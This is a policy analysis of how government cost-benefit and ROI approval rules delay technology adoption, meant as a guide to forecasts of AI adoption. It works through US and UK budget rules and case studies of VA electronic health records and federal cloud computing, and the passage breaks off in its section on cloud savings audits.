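# How return-on-investment rules in government affect forecasts of AI adoption

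## How governments decide whether a technology is worth buying

Before a public body spends money on a new technology, its officials usually have to show that the benefits will exceed the costs. The idea comes from business, where return on investment (ROI) compares what an investor gets back with what they put in. An ROI gate is a rule that lets officials release money for a technology only when its measured or projected benefits exceed its costs. The evidence usually comes from a business case, which sets out a project's costs, benefits and alternatives for the officials who approve spending, or from a pilot, a time-limited trial with a small group that informs a decision on wider use.

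A tax office or hospital may not rely on an AI system for a piece of work until years after the system can do it. Forecasters can use how long return-on-investment rules delayed earlier technologies as a guide to AI adoption only if those rules account for much of this gap.

The United States and the United Kingdom both publish detailed rules. The US rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that assembles the president's budget, which issues them as circulars. Circular A-11 covers how agencies write and submit budget requests, and Circular A-94 covers how they compare benefits with costs. The UK finance ministry, HM Treasury, publishes its rules in a manual called the Green Book.

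### One purchase, from request to renewal

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a federal agency that pays disability benefits wants software that summarises claim files for its 1,000 caseworkers. It hopes to start in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, and it needs new money from Congress.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* (2025), budget planning starts about 18 months before the fiscal year. OMB usually sends agencies instructions in the spring. Offices within each agency then write requests, which the agency merges into one. OMB's examiners review the result, senior officials and the president settle it, and OMB tells each agency what it may ask Congress for, a step called passback. The fiscal 2027 dates come from OMB's *Summary of Requirements* (2025), a section of Circular A-11. From October 2026 onward, the table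 follows the invented agency.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Planning for fiscal 2027 begins |
| 8 September 2025 | The agency's request is due at OMB |
| Late November 2025 | Passback |
| 2 February 2026 | Scheduled date for the president's budget to reach Congress |
| 1 October 2026 | Fiscal 2027 begins; the agency can spend if Congress has passed the money |
| October 2026 to March 2027 | Six-month pilot |
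| September 2027 | First budget request that can use the pilot's results |
| 1 October 2028 | Money for all 1,000 caseworkers, at the earliest |

The agency needs three and a half years to go from first planning to full rollout if everyone meets their deadlines, but people often miss them. Scholtes (2026) reported in *Trump to send Congress his budget request April 3* that the White House planned to send the fiscal 2027 budget two months late. When Congress misses its own deadline, it usually passes a temporary measure that keeps existing programmes running but does little for a purchase that has not started. The agency could save a year by asking for the rollout money in September 2026, but the pilot would not have begun by then.

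A Brookings Institution fellow who studies federal AI use writes in TechRadar's *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI* that this budget calendar makes agencies predict AI's capabilities a year and a half ahead, though nobody can predict well how the technology will develop. Agencies do have limited room to move money after Congress has appropriated it, and they can buy a subscription small enough to fit inside an existing software budget without waiting for a new request.

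Under OMB's *Basic Justification Materials* (2025), another section of A-11, agencies' budget requests must compare a programme's total benefits with its total costs, and the marginal benefits of extra money with the marginal costs. Agencies should use numbers as far as possible, and OMB accepts judgement alongside them. Agencies must also identify any reorganisation that results from technology spending and yields budget savings. For capital assets, OMB describes a sound business case as "a best practice". Notes on the Crises (2026), drawing on the legal scholar Eloise Pasachoff, treats this power over the form and content of requests as OMB's first lever over agency policy. The 2025 edition dropped the separate submission of evidence that agencies used to send with their budgets, as well as a set of milestones for planning technology investments.

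Circular A-94 sets the rules for calculating whether a federal project is worth its cost. The current text dates from October 1992. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) reinstated it and revoked a 2023 revision. Agencies must follow the circular in analyses they send to OMB to support budget proposals, but OMB only suggests it for their internal planning. According to OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), it applies to decisions to "initiate, renew, or expand" projects with measurable effects over three or more years, so it arguably does not cover a one-year subscription with no further commitment.

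Once Congress has provided the money, OMB releases it in portions and the agency can sign a contract. The agency's chief information officer must approve the contract, a requirement Congress added in 2014 to its 1996 rules on federal technology investment. OMB's *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability and Oversight of Federal Technology* (March 2026) tightened supervision of this step, and ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported that the officers must send OMB monthly reports from May. An official statement on the policy, *Cutting the Waste*, emphasizes prices and duplicate purchases rather than whether the software pays for itself.

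Our agency might then run a pilot, giving the software to 50 caseworkers and comparing them with 50 similar colleagues who lack it. The comparison group provides an estimate of the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the software. Without that group, the agency cannot tell the effect of the software from the effect of a quiet month. Whether a pilot happens at all may depend on permission from senior leaders, which no circular covers. Several technologists told the Brookings fellow that successful AI pilots depended heavily on those leaders explicitly allowing staff to experiment.

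OMB's guidance calls studies of whether the expected benefits arrived only "potentially valuable," though it says agencies should have a plan for periodic evaluation. When a trial or promotional price ends and an agency must decide whether to renew, A-94 tells analysts to ignore past costs and benefits and count only future ones, so a disappointing first year matters only as evidence about the second year.

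### Where the British process differs

In Britain, the Treasury and departments settle overall budgets first, and a business case then releases money for a particular project within a department's budget. A department therefore doesn't have to justify the software in a budget request more than a year ahead, but it does have to justify it several times. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* describes three stages for a project. A strategic outline case explains why change is needed and narrows the options. An outline business case analyses the shortlist in detail and picks a preferred option. A full business case follows the procurement, once suppliers have given their prices.

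Each document assesses the proposal in five parts, which the Treasury calls cases. The strategic case gives the reasons for acting, the economic case identifies the option with the best value to society, and the commercial case explains how the department will buy it. The financial case covers whether public bodies can afford it, and the management case covers whether they can deliver it. The department must compare its options with business as usual, the outcome it expects if current arrangements continue. It must also correct for optimism bias, the tendency of people who propose projects to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits, by raising its cost estimates and lowering its benefit estimates before calculating value. It should base the size of the correction on its own past errors.

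The Green Book is mandatory for central departments, but in one respect it is less strict than it seems next to the American rules. Officials must not reject a proposal because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below a fixed number. The Treasury says that even a proposal whose measured benefits are smaller than its costs may be good value if it brings important benefits that nobody can price. It wrote this because people had been relying too heavily on the ratio, a problem that HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found was continuing. Studies of how these rules affect adoption have to allow for officials who apply a stricter test than the written one.

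### Net present value

The standard test in both countries adds up benefits minus costs over the life of a project and gives less weight to later years, because people prefer to have a benefit sooner. The result is the net present value, or NPV:

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + i)ᵗ

Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, i is the yearly discount rate, and the sum runs from year 0 to the last year of the project. Under A-94, programmes with a positive NPV are generally preferable and agencies should generally avoid those with a negative one.

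Suppose the claims software costs $1 million to set up in year 0 and then yields $280,000 a year, net of running costs, for four years. The gain is $120,000 before discounting, and the discounted gain depends on the rate used. The rates below are real, meaning they apply to sums adjusted for general inflation.

| Rate | When it applies | Present value of benefits | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | US, when all the benefits are savings to the federal government | $1,087,000 | +$87,000 |
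| 3.5% | UK, standard rate | $1,028,000 | +$28,000 |
| 7% | US, when benefits go to the public, or to both and the analyst cannot separate the costs | $948,000 | −$52,000 |

The lowest rate reflects what the Treasury pays to borrow. For a four-year project, it is the average of the three-year and five-year rates that OMB (2026) published in March. The 7% rate approximates what private investment earned before tax in the years before 1992. A-94 uses information technology as its example of an investment that helps both the agency and the public, since it can lower administrative costs and speed up claims processing. The effect is a little perverse, because software that partly helps claimants faces a harder test than software with the same total benefit that only helps the agency, unless the analyst can separate the cost of each benefit.

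For something as short-lived as software, though, errors in the benefit estimate will usually matter more than the discount rate. At 1.2%, the project breaks even if the yearly benefit is about $257,500, so an 8% shortfall would eliminate the gain. Under the Green Book, every appraisal should include this break-even figure, called a switching value.

### Savings that free no money

Much of the benefit of office software is saved staff time, which is hard to put in a budget. A cashable saving lets a government cut a budget or move money elsewhere. The Green Book calls this a cash-releasing benefit and gives the example of an efficiency saving that reduces labour costs. Time that staff save and then spend on other work is still a benefit, but it doesn't change anyone's income or spending.

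If the agency instead rented a simpler tool for its 1,000 caseworkers at $300 a person a year, and it saved each of them half an hour a week, they would save 23,000 hours over 46 working weeks. If an hour of a caseworker's time costs the agency $50, those hours would be worth $1.15 million a year, while the licences would cost $300,000. The tool would easily pass the economic test.

The hours saved add up to about 13 full-time jobs, but they are spread across 1,000 people at half an hour each, so managers cannot cut salaries to match. The agency pays the same wages as before plus $300,000. To save money from this time, it would have to leave vacancies unfilled, cut overtime or end a contract for temporary staff. The Green Book puts value to society in the economic case and affordability in the financial case, and a tool like this can do well in the first and badly in the second.

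Even the economic result depends on an assumption about what caseworkers do with the half hour they save. The realisation share is the fraction of the time saved that turns into extra or better output. If it is 100%, the full $1.15 million counts. If it is below about 26%, the tool costs more than it returns. Measuring the time saved, however carefully, cannot reveal this, so somebody has to measure output too.

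### Why the return is hard to measure

A company that buys the same tool can at least look at its sales, but an agency that pays benefits has none. Under A-94, analysts should value a benefit by what people would be willing to pay for it, starting from market prices where they exist. No market price exists for getting a claim decided two weeks earlier, so analysts have to infer a value from something else or leave the time saved unvalued.

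Outcomes also have several causes, often in different offices. The Green Book gives the example of a railway to a new town. The signals have no value without the track and stations, so assigning them a share of the benefits is neither credible nor useful. The Treasury recommends justifying the railway as a whole and then asking only which signals do the job best. Much government technology is like the signals. A database shared by three agencies may be essential to all their results but have no measurable return of its own.

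The benefit may show up in someone else's budget, or in none. If better summaries lead to fewer wrong decisions, claimants gain, and so do the tribunals that hear their appeals. Both governments tell analysts to count all of this: A-94 puts social net benefits ahead of benefits to the federal government, and the Green Book covers everyone who lives in the United Kingdom. But the manager who signs the contract pays out of one budget and has to defend it, so they can follow every instruction on appraisal and still turn down software that mostly helps other people. I suspect the gates stop the most purchases in cases like this, although neither document states this.

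### Adoption curves, lags and levels

To judge whether a rule delayed a technology, we need to measure how fast the technology spread. An adoption curve plots the share of institutions using a technology over time. It is often S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then leveling off as the last institutions adopt. A common formula for the share at time t is the logistic curve, p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where m is the year in which half of the institutions have adopted and k sets the steepness. The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and a given share of institutions using it.

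A return-on-investment rule could delay adoption, slow it, or lower its ceiling. With a steepness of k = 0.8 and a midpoint of m = 5 years, adoption reaches 10% after about 2.3 years and 90% after about 7.7. A rule that made every institution wait two more years would push both dates back by two years. A rule that halved the steepness but left the 10% date unchanged would delay the halfway point by almost three years and the 90% point by five and a half, though early figures would look much the same as without the rule. The ceiling could fall if some institutions never manage to justify the purchase.

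It also matters what counts as adoption. Staff may have access to a tool, they may actually use it, or the institution may have rebuilt a procedure around it, which is embedded adoption. At the benefits agency, access means that 1,000 caseworkers have a licence, and use means that they open the software when a thick file arrives. Embedded adoption would mean that the agency has rewritten its procedure so that every claim starts with a machine summary, with new rules on who checks it and new staffing to match. Each level has its own adoption curve and its own lag. An ROI gate on purchases directly affects access, and it affects the other two only through access or renewal.

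### The argument under test

The case for adjusting AI forecasts in the light of ROI rules has four premises:

1. The gates bind. They change what agencies buy or when they buy it, and do not merely add paperwork to decisions that officials have already made.
2. The gates delayed earlier technologies, by long enough to matter.
3. AI resembles those technologies in the respects that caused the delay.
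4. Institutional adoption sets the date of AI's wider effects on the economy and on governing.

If all four hold, a forecast based only on what AI systems can do puts the resulting changes too early by roughly the length of the lag.

The figures on federal AI use don't show whether approval rules limit adoption. The Brookings fellow counts about 700 uses of AI that agencies reported in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, even though budgeting begins 18 months ahead. Part of that increase comes from changes in reporting, and the count includes both small experiments and systems that many people rely on. Five large agencies account for more than half of all reported uses, and in 2025 the average large agency reported 211 while the average small one reported five. Perhaps only well-staffed agencies can get through the approval process, but a shortage of staff at small agencies would explain the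 pattern equally well, even if the rules had no effect.

Other obstacles make the effect of the gates hard to isolate. The same article lists security authorisations designed for software that rarely changes, a law on data collection that can add six to nine months of OMB review, a culture that rewards caution, and hiring, with the government seeking AI skills in fewer than 3% of the more than 56,000 technical jobs it has advertised since 2016. When several of these processes run at the same time, the slowest determines the total delay, so abolishing a 12-month business case saves no time if a security review takes 18 months.

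Governments could adopt AI more slowly or more quickly than they adopted earlier technologies. Because AI changes quickly, a business case may describe a product that no longer exists by the time the money arrives, and officials may have to start again. But a supplier can also add a much better model to an existing subscription overnight, without the agency having to request more money.

The last premise is stronger for governing than for the economy, because these return-on-investment rules apply to public money. If a government took ten years longer than private firms to adopt AI, the firms would mostly go ahead without it, except where they need a public body's permission, payment or data.

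## Electronic health records: veterans' hospitals and the 2009 subsidy

Electronic health records provide a fairly direct test of the first two premises, that approval rules change what institutions buy and that they delayed earlier technologies long enough to matter. These records hold a patient's notes, medications, test results and medical history where any clinician in the hospital can read them. Staff at the federal hospitals for military veterans built their own system, partly against orders, and all of those hospitals had computers running by 1985. Private hospitals had to justify the expense out of their own income, and most waited to adopt electronic records until the federal government started paying them to do so in 2011.

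### A system that headquarters tried to stop

In the late 1970s the Veterans Administration (VA), now the Department of Veterans Affairs, had about 170 hospitals and clinics. Its central computing department planned to serve them from regional centres. Each centre would have a mainframe, a large shared computer that hospital staff would reach over leased lines. George Timson's *The History of the Hardhats* gives the fullest account of how that plan lost. Timson wrote some of the rival software and does not try to be neutral, so his dates are more reliable than his portraits of opponents.

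Late in 1977 Ted O'Neill and Marty Johnson moved from the National Bureau of Standards to a small office in the VA's medical department. They had helped make the programming language MUMPS an official standard and wanted to bring it to every VA hospital. They looked for hospital staff who were already writing software and found a psychology system under way in Salt Lake City, a nutrition program for diabetics in Lexington, Kentucky, and a nuclear medicine system in Albany. In 1978 the office helped bring in experienced MUMPS programmers from outside. Timson began writing common routines for storing and finding records, so that programmers in different hospitals would not each have to write their own.

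The money came through on 30 September 1978, the last night of the fiscal year. Headquarters had reserves that would lapse at midnight, and O'Neill estimated that he steered about $5 million of them into computers. The need to use funds before they lapse is a very weak test for public spending. According to NIST, the successor to the Bureau of Standards, about 20 VA centres received minicomputers that year.

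The central computing department had a staff and budget hundreds of times larger than O'Neill's office, and by February 1979 the office was effectively gone. In Columbia, Missouri, a programmer came back from lunch to find people crating up his computer. Most of the programmers kept their jobs because they worked for individual hospitals, not headquarters, and they carried on without permission for three years. They bought computers as "word processors" to avoid alerting Washington. Many of these machines had no tape drive, so the programmers moved software between hospitals over slow modems or carried the disk packs by hand. A group of Finnish universities and hospitals started translating the software before the VA had approved it.

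Opposition from physicians settled the matter. When headquarters ordered hospitals to switch off several of the programs, doctors who relied on them refused to accept the order. Their national association supported them, and the journalist Nancy Tomich reported the dispute in *U.S. Medicine*. In November 1981 the programmers loaded their software onto two computers in a Washington hotel suite and showed it to VA doctors in town for a conference. A month later the VA's chief medical director withdrew the orders against MUMPS computers, and on 18 February 1982 the head of the agency signed an order making the system official. The VA renamed it VistA in 1996.

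The system spread quickly after the 1982 order. WorldVistA, an organisation that promotes the software, cites the VA's own history as showing that every VA medical centre had its computers running by 1985, seven years after the first batch of machines. But these dates measure access more than routine use. NIST dates the part of the system that doctors use to order tests and read the results to 1993, eleven years after official approval.

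The ban lasted about three years, so headquarters delayed adoption by at most about that long, and probably less, because the programmers used the time to write software that the hospitals would have needed anyway. In Timson's telling, headquarters objected to scattered, uncoordinated computing and never asked whether a particular program was worth its cost. The ban was therefore not strictly an ROI gate, but it worked much like one because it withheld official money from a technology that existed and that doctors wanted.

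The bypass also produced the evidence that a business case would have needed. By 1981 the VA could compare software its doctors used daily with a central system that was still a plan. Staff who now use AI without a central decision might supply the same kind of evidence. But people tell the story of VistA because it worked. A hospital programmer who bought a "word processor" in 1979 and wrote something useless would have left little trace, so VistA's success cannot show how often a bypass succeeds.

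After twenty years of local freedom to adapt the software, the VA had 130 different versions of VistA by 2001, according to the National Security Archive's *Timeline*. That year it began a project to standardise them, which it expected to cost $11 billion and finish in 2018.

### Why private hospitals waited

The most commonly quoted figure from 2009 is that 9% of American hospitals had a basic electronic record system. That figure uses a narrow definition of "basic", so it is not an exact comparison with the VA's system in 1985. Even so, most private hospitals went more than two decades without the kind of system that a public agency had shown to be possible.

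A large part of the explanation is probably that a private hospital paid for the system while others received much of the benefit. The VA both provides and pays for its patients' care, and may treat the same veteran for decades. If the record shows that another VA hospital scanned a patient last month, the VA avoids paying for a second scan. At a private hospital, an insurer or Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, usually pays a fee for each scan. If the hospital's doctor finds the earlier scan and cancels the new one, the insurer saves money and the hospital loses income. A shared record may also make it easier for a patient to move to a competitor.

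Suppose a hospital would pay $20 million over ten years for a record system. The system would save the hospital $16 million in clerical work, storage and lost files, and save insurers and patients another $14 million in repeated tests and avoidable complications. Society would gain $10 million, but the hospital would lose $4 million, so its finance director could write a careful and honest business case and still reject the system. A better estimate or a longer pilot would not change that decision, because the hospital would still lose money. A $5 million subsidy would make the same software worth buying for the hospital.

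Economists call this a market failure. Julia Adler-Milstein, who studies health information technology, used the term in the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) when she suggested that governments should perhaps use such incentives more widely. An official faces the same problem when software mostly helps another agency's budget. The managed-care journal AJMC reported that small and rural hospitals still lagged after the payments started, which suggests that shortages of money or technical staff also slowed adoption.

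### What the payments did

The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009 changed the calculation for hospitals by offering them payments if they adopted electronic records and used them in ways that met federal rules ("meaningful use"). From 2015, hospitals in the Medicare part of the scheme that fell short faced financial penalties. The American Hospital Association, in AHA (2017), put the whole incentive programme at $27 billion, including payments to other providers. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* puts the amount paid to acute care hospitals at $21 billion. That averages $4.9 million for each of the 4,268 eligible hospitals in the main study of the programme.

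To estimate how adoption would have grown without the subsidy, Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) compared eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones, using eight years of the hospital association's annual survey. Only short-term acute care hospitals, the ordinary kind that treat patients for days rather than months, could receive the money. The researchers measured how many percentage points each group's adoption rate gained per year, first in 2008 to 2010 and then in 2011 to 2015, when the scheme was running.

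| Hospitals | Yearly gain, 2008–10 | Yearly gain, 2011–15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for payments | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 |
| Not eligible | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 |
| Difference between the changes | | | 7.8 |

The ineligible hospitals sped up too, perhaps because record systems were getting better and more familiar. If the eligible hospitals would have sped up by the same amount without the money, the payments added the remaining 7.8 points a year, or about 39 points over five years.

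In the same figures, the eligible hospitals gained about 71 percentage points in five years. That gain would have taken 22 years at their old pace, or 11 years if they had also sped up as much as the ineligible hospitals did. The payments therefore brought this adoption forward by roughly 6 to 17 years. Few figures in this field come closer to measuring how long a buyer's own cost-benefit test delays a technology when the benefits go to others.

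The range is wide because eligible and ineligible hospitals are not fully comparable. Ineligible hospitals do different work and were hardly adopting records at all from 2008 to 2010, while eligible hospitals had already started up the S-shaped curve. Under the logistic formula, a group at 10% adoption that gains 3.2 points a year would speed up without any subsidy, peaking at about 9 points a year when half its members have adopted. The eligible hospitals averaged 14.2 points, so by this estimate the payments still had a large effect, at least 5 points a year. The comparison may also understate the act's effect, because ineligible hospitals would have benefited too if suppliers used the new business to improve their products.

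The study also cannot separate the effect of the payments from that of the penalties, since hospitals planning a purchase in 2012 may already have had the 2015 deadline in mind. The payments changed when adoption happened, but the result does not support the stronger claim, in Health Data Management's report, that adoption would not have happened without the investment.

If the payments raised adoption by 39 percentage points, about 1,660 hospitals had electronic records by 2015 that would not otherwise have had them. The $21 billion then works out to about $12.6 million per additional adopter. That is two and a half times the average payment, because the government also paid hospitals that would have bought a system anyway. Any subsidy for a technology that is already spreading has this problem, and it gets worse the later the subsidy starts.

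### Whether care became cheaper or better

The survey recorded whether hospitals had an electronic records system but not how their doctors used it, so these figures don't show whether the records served their purpose. When Adler-Milstein's university asked her whether the programme was good value, she said it was hard to say. She did not expect it to feel like money well spent at the time, because the records had many problems, but she thought it would a decade later, according to Medical Xpress' *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). Fierce Healthcare reported that her co-author, Ashish Jha, wrote on the day of publication that the hard part would be using the records to improve care.

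So the two researchers who had shown that the subsidy increased adoption treated its benefits to patients as still to come. The economic case for the subsidy depends on those benefits. The hypothetical hospital above deserved its $5 million only because its system produced $14 million of benefits for other people, and counting systems does not show whether benefits of that size arrived. The adoption study also did not examine whether savings in medical costs follow the same curve as adoption. A forecaster who saw that most hospitals had electronic records in 2015 therefore could not have used the study to predict when those savings would arrive.

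### Replacing VistA

The VA's hospitals, by contrast, had used electronic records for decades and needed to replace their system, VistA. It was costly to maintain and poor at exchanging records with the Defense Department and with private doctors who treat veterans. Harris (2026) reports in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* that the VA abandoned three replacement efforts after 2001 because of poor planning, high costs and features that were never delivered. Carol Harris directs technology audits at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

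The fourth effort started in June 2017, when the VA's secretary announced that the department would buy the commercial system the Defense Department was already installing. The main argument was that military and VA doctors could work from a single record for each patient. In May 2018 the VA signed a ten-year contract with the supplier, Cerner, with a ceiling of about $10 billion. Oracle bought Cerner in 2022. Cost estimates then changed substantially.

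| Date | Source of the figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | VA contract ceiling | about $10 billion | Cerner's work only |
| 2019 | VA | about $16 billion | The whole programme |
| 2022 | Institute for Defense Analyses | $49.8 billion | $32.7 billion to install over 13 years, $17.1 billion to run for 15 |
| December 2025 | VA | $37.2 billion | Described as the whole life cycle |
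| September 2026 | VA deputy secretary | about $48 billion | $37 billion to install by 2031, $11 billion to run |
| 2026 | VA estimate given to Congress | over $56 billion | $37 billion to install, over $19 billion to run for ten years |

Healthcare Dive reported the 2019 figure, and MeriTalk reported the one from December 2025. The last row comes from Washington Technology's *House panel subpoenas Oracle heads over VA health record overhaul’s ballooning costs* (2026), in which the House committee's chairman objects that even this total omits some past spending and any allowance for risk. The jump from $16 billion to $49.8 billion is partly due to the estimates covering different periods. But the 2022 estimate for installation alone was about twice the VA's entire 2019 figure.

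In August 2026 the VA raised the contract ceiling to $27 billion. Contracting documents attributed the increase to unexpected complexity and changes made for individual hospitals (quoted in Will, 2026, *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract*). At a hearing in September the deputy secretary, Paul Lawrence, conceded that the $48 billion estimate was not independent (Oliverio, *VA Said Electronic Health Record Modernization Would Cost $10 Billion*). By mid-November auditors were still waiting for the records behind a VA estimate of $56.5 billion (Oliverio, 2026, *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B*).

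The supplier's price was a poor guide to the total cost from the start. By March 2025 the VA had committed $13.84 billion, of which Harris counts $5.85 billion, or 42%, under the main contract. The rest was for computer infrastructure, programme management and the VA's own health and technology offices, so a business case based on the contract alone would have missed more than half of the total.

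An early underestimate of cost can also protect a project later. If the new system were worth $40 billion over its life (an invented figure, ignoring discounting), it would pass an ROI gate by $24 billion at the 2019 estimate and fail by about $10 billion at the 2022 estimate. But A-94 leaves out past spending, so once the VA has spent $13.84 billion, only the remaining $36 billion or so counts, and the project passes again. Each decision follows the rules, yet the VA ends up with a system it would have rejected had it known the full cost at the start. Whether this describes the real programme depends on what the system is worth and on the cost of keeping VistA, which the example leaves out.

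Adoption was slow after the project was approved in 2018. The VA began using the new records system at its first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, in October 2020, and added four more hospitals in 2022. In April 2023 it halted the rollout because veterans and clinicians kept reporting that the system did not meet expectations. It made one exception, for a hospital near Chicago that it runs jointly with the Defense Department.

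Installation resumed in April 2026 and went much faster than before, reaching 13 hospitals in six months, according to GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, published in November. That brought the total to 19 of about 170 hospitals, or 11%, more than eight years after the VA signed the contract. The VA plans to add 26 more in 2027 and wants to finish by November 2031. It would then have to install the system at the remaining 125 or so hospitals in under four years, or more than 30 a year.

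The VA judges the new sites partly by 15 "return to normal" measures, such as how many operations and emergency patients a hospital handles. Officials told GAO that the first four hospitals, in Michigan, were generally meeting their targets. Lawrence said that each wave of hospitals had reported fewer technical problems than the one before. However, GAO had not checked whether the measures were valid (EconoTimes, *VA Plans 26 EHR Deployments in 2027 as GAO Flags Scheduling Gaps*, 2026), and a survey of users was still incomplete. At the September hearing, a congressman raised reports that one hospital's changeover had cancelled about 300 dermatology referrals, some of them for cancer patients. The association of VA physicians and dentists asked for a pause until independent reviewers had looked at patient safety (Graham, *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health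 record system*, 2026).

Even if every hospital meets its targets for returning to normal, it will only be doing as well as before, with a more expensive system. The VA expects the gains to come from sharing records, and a count of operations will not measure those gains.

The Defense Department installed the same product, configured differently, between 2017 and March 2024, about seven years from first hospital to last. The VA will take eleven if it keeps to its schedule. Both departments bought the same software under the same budget rules, so the four-year difference must come from how each carried out the installation or from differences between their hospitals.

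## Cloud computing in US agencies: a default rule without a record of savings

Unlike the VA's records system, which was one very large purchase, cloud computing reached federal agencies through thousands of smaller ones. An agency that uses the cloud rents storage, processing power or finished software from a supplier's data centres, usually paying for what it uses, instead of buying and running its own machines. In December 2010 the White House told agencies to choose the cloud unless they had a good reason not to. If having to justify new technology had been the main thing slowing agencies down, cloud spending should have risen quickly, but by 2017 it was only about 3% of their technology budgets.

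### What agencies had to prove

The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 comes close to making ROI a legal condition for investing in information systems. It requires agency heads to set minimum criteria for these investments, including a quantified projection of net return, adjusted for risk. According to GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2019), the act also requires OMB to track the results of major investments and report their net benefits to Congress. In October 1996 OMB's director, Franklin Raines, listed eight conditions for funding a system. One was an expected return at least equal to that of other uses of the money, with better service counted as a return alongside lower costs.

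OMB enforced these conditions through the annual budget. Each agency listed all its technology investments and submitted a business case for each major one, updated every year. OMB defined major investments as those that were costly, important to the agency's mission or visible to its leaders, and agencies set their own cut-offs within that definition. Other investments appeared on the list with a short description and a budget figure, and the agency decided for itself whether the return was good enough.

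Many cloud services could start well below any such cut-off. *Federal Cloud Computing Strategy* (Kundra, 2011) describes an Army recruiting centre that needed new software in 2008 to keep track of the people it met. Bids to upgrade its old system ran from $500,000 to over $1 million, while the first pilots of a rented service cost as little as $54,000. Kundra, then the government's chief information officer, argued that agencies could start small, look at the results and cancel weak projects cheaply. An agency that buys this way can gather evidence by using the service instead of having to predict everything in advance.

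In December 2014 Congress passed the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA). It gave chief information officers a say over contracts and required OMB to develop standard measures of cost savings and report savings to Congress every quarter. The Clinger-Cohen Act had mostly required agencies to project a return before a purchase, and FITARA strengthened the requirement for evidence afterwards.

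### Reversing the burden of proof

*25 Point Implementation Plan to Reform Federal Information Technology Management* (Kundra, 2010) set out a new policy called Cloud First, which required agencies to default to the cloud for new systems "whenever a secure, reliable, cost-effective cloud option exists". Officials who wanted a cloud service no longer had to show that it was better than the agency's own servers, and those who wanted servers were now supposed to show that no suitable cloud service existed.

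The rule kept a return-on-investment test by letting agencies reject cloud services they judged not cost-effective. It also required each agency to name three services to move to the cloud within three months, move the first within a year and move all three within 18 months.

The quota worked fairly well. GAO checked seven agencies in July 2012 and found that all of them had named their three services and moved one on time. Two expected to miss the final deadline by a few months. But 19 of the 20 migration plans it examined lacked at least one required element, such as estimated costs or performance goals. Agencies could therefore meet the deadlines without recording the figures later needed to calculate a return.

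The default had much less effect on investments outside the quota. In 2012 OMB began requiring agencies to evaluate every investment for the cloud, including systems already in use, and to report with their budgets whether they had done so. Two years later the same seven agencies had not considered the cloud for about 67% of their investments, according to GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2014). Most of these were old systems that the agencies planned to review only when it was time to modernise or replace them. The Treasury Department still followed that practice in 2018, although OMB's policy did not allow it.

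Elsewhere, agencies eventually carried out the evaluations. By October 2018, 16 large agencies had assessed 84% of the 6,157 investments they planned for fiscal 2019, but they expected only 11% to use the cloud. The Defense Department lowers the average, since it held 44% of the investments and reported that 3% of them used the cloud. Without it the figure is about 17%, but most evaluations still ended with the system staying where it was.

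### How much spending moved

In 2011 Kundra estimated that $20 billion of the government's $80 billion technology budget, or 25%, could move to the cloud. The figure was the sum of agencies' own estimates, and he called it a "potential target" but gave no date. The share that moved is hard to track because the counting method changed.

| Fiscal year | What the figure compares | Cloud share |
|---|---|---|
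| 2012 | Cloud spending and technology budgets at seven agencies | 1% |
| 2014 | The same, at the same seven agencies | 2% |
| 2015 to 2017 | Reported cloud and technology spending at 16 agencies | 3% each year |
| 2025 | Requests for cloud-related programmes and all civilian technology | 11–12% |
| About 2025 | Yearly cloud contracts and the whole federal technology budget | About 7% |

The first three rows come from GAO's audits of 2014 and 2019 and probably understate total cloud spending. OMB staff told the auditors in 2019 that the public figures showed only a fraction of actual spending. Some agencies had counted staff and electricity, others had counted only contracts, and the Defense Department had labelled some systems as cloud services by mistake. When GAO asked for spending on each cloud investment worth at least $1 million over its life, the 16 agencies reported $296 million for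 2015 and $1.38 billion for 2017. These two totals are not fully comparable because the Defense Department had no figure for 2015, and the health department alone accounts for $468 million of the increase.

Civilian agencies then stopped publishing their cloud spending, according to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing in the FY 2025 Federal IT Budget Request* (2024). GovWin IQ, a market research service, instead searched programme descriptions for cloud-related keywords, as Data Center Dynamics reported, and found $8.3 billion in requests for fiscal 2025. A later count in Washington Technology's *Treasury’s funding request for IRS cloud tech far outpaces other civilian agencies* (2024) came to almost $9 billion. The White House (2024) proposed $75 billion for civilian technology in fiscal 2025, which gives the 11–12% cloud share in the table. That share is probably too high, since a programme that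 uses the cloud may spend much of its budget on other things.

The 7% comes from GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026), which puts yearly spending on cloud contracts at over $10 billion, up from $2.3 billion ten years earlier, and the planned federal technology budget for 2025 at about $140 billion. The percentage could be too high or too low because officials give each contract a single product code. A contract mostly for cloud services counts in full, while cloud services bought as a small part of other contracts aren't counted. GAO considered the database too imprecise to calculate a total from it.

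If the true share is around 10%, agencies have gone less than halfway to Kundra's 25% in fourteen years. The comparison is slightly unfair, because services that get cheaper in the cloud take up a smaller share of the budget. If agencies had moved all $20 billion of services and their cost had fallen by 30%, the saving Kundra expected on data centres, the cloud's share of the budget would have been 19%.

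### What the audits found about savings

Kundra's plan had promised substantial savings. As an example, it cited a contract to move email to the cloud at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies. According to the plan, the move would halve the cost and save about $15 million over five years.

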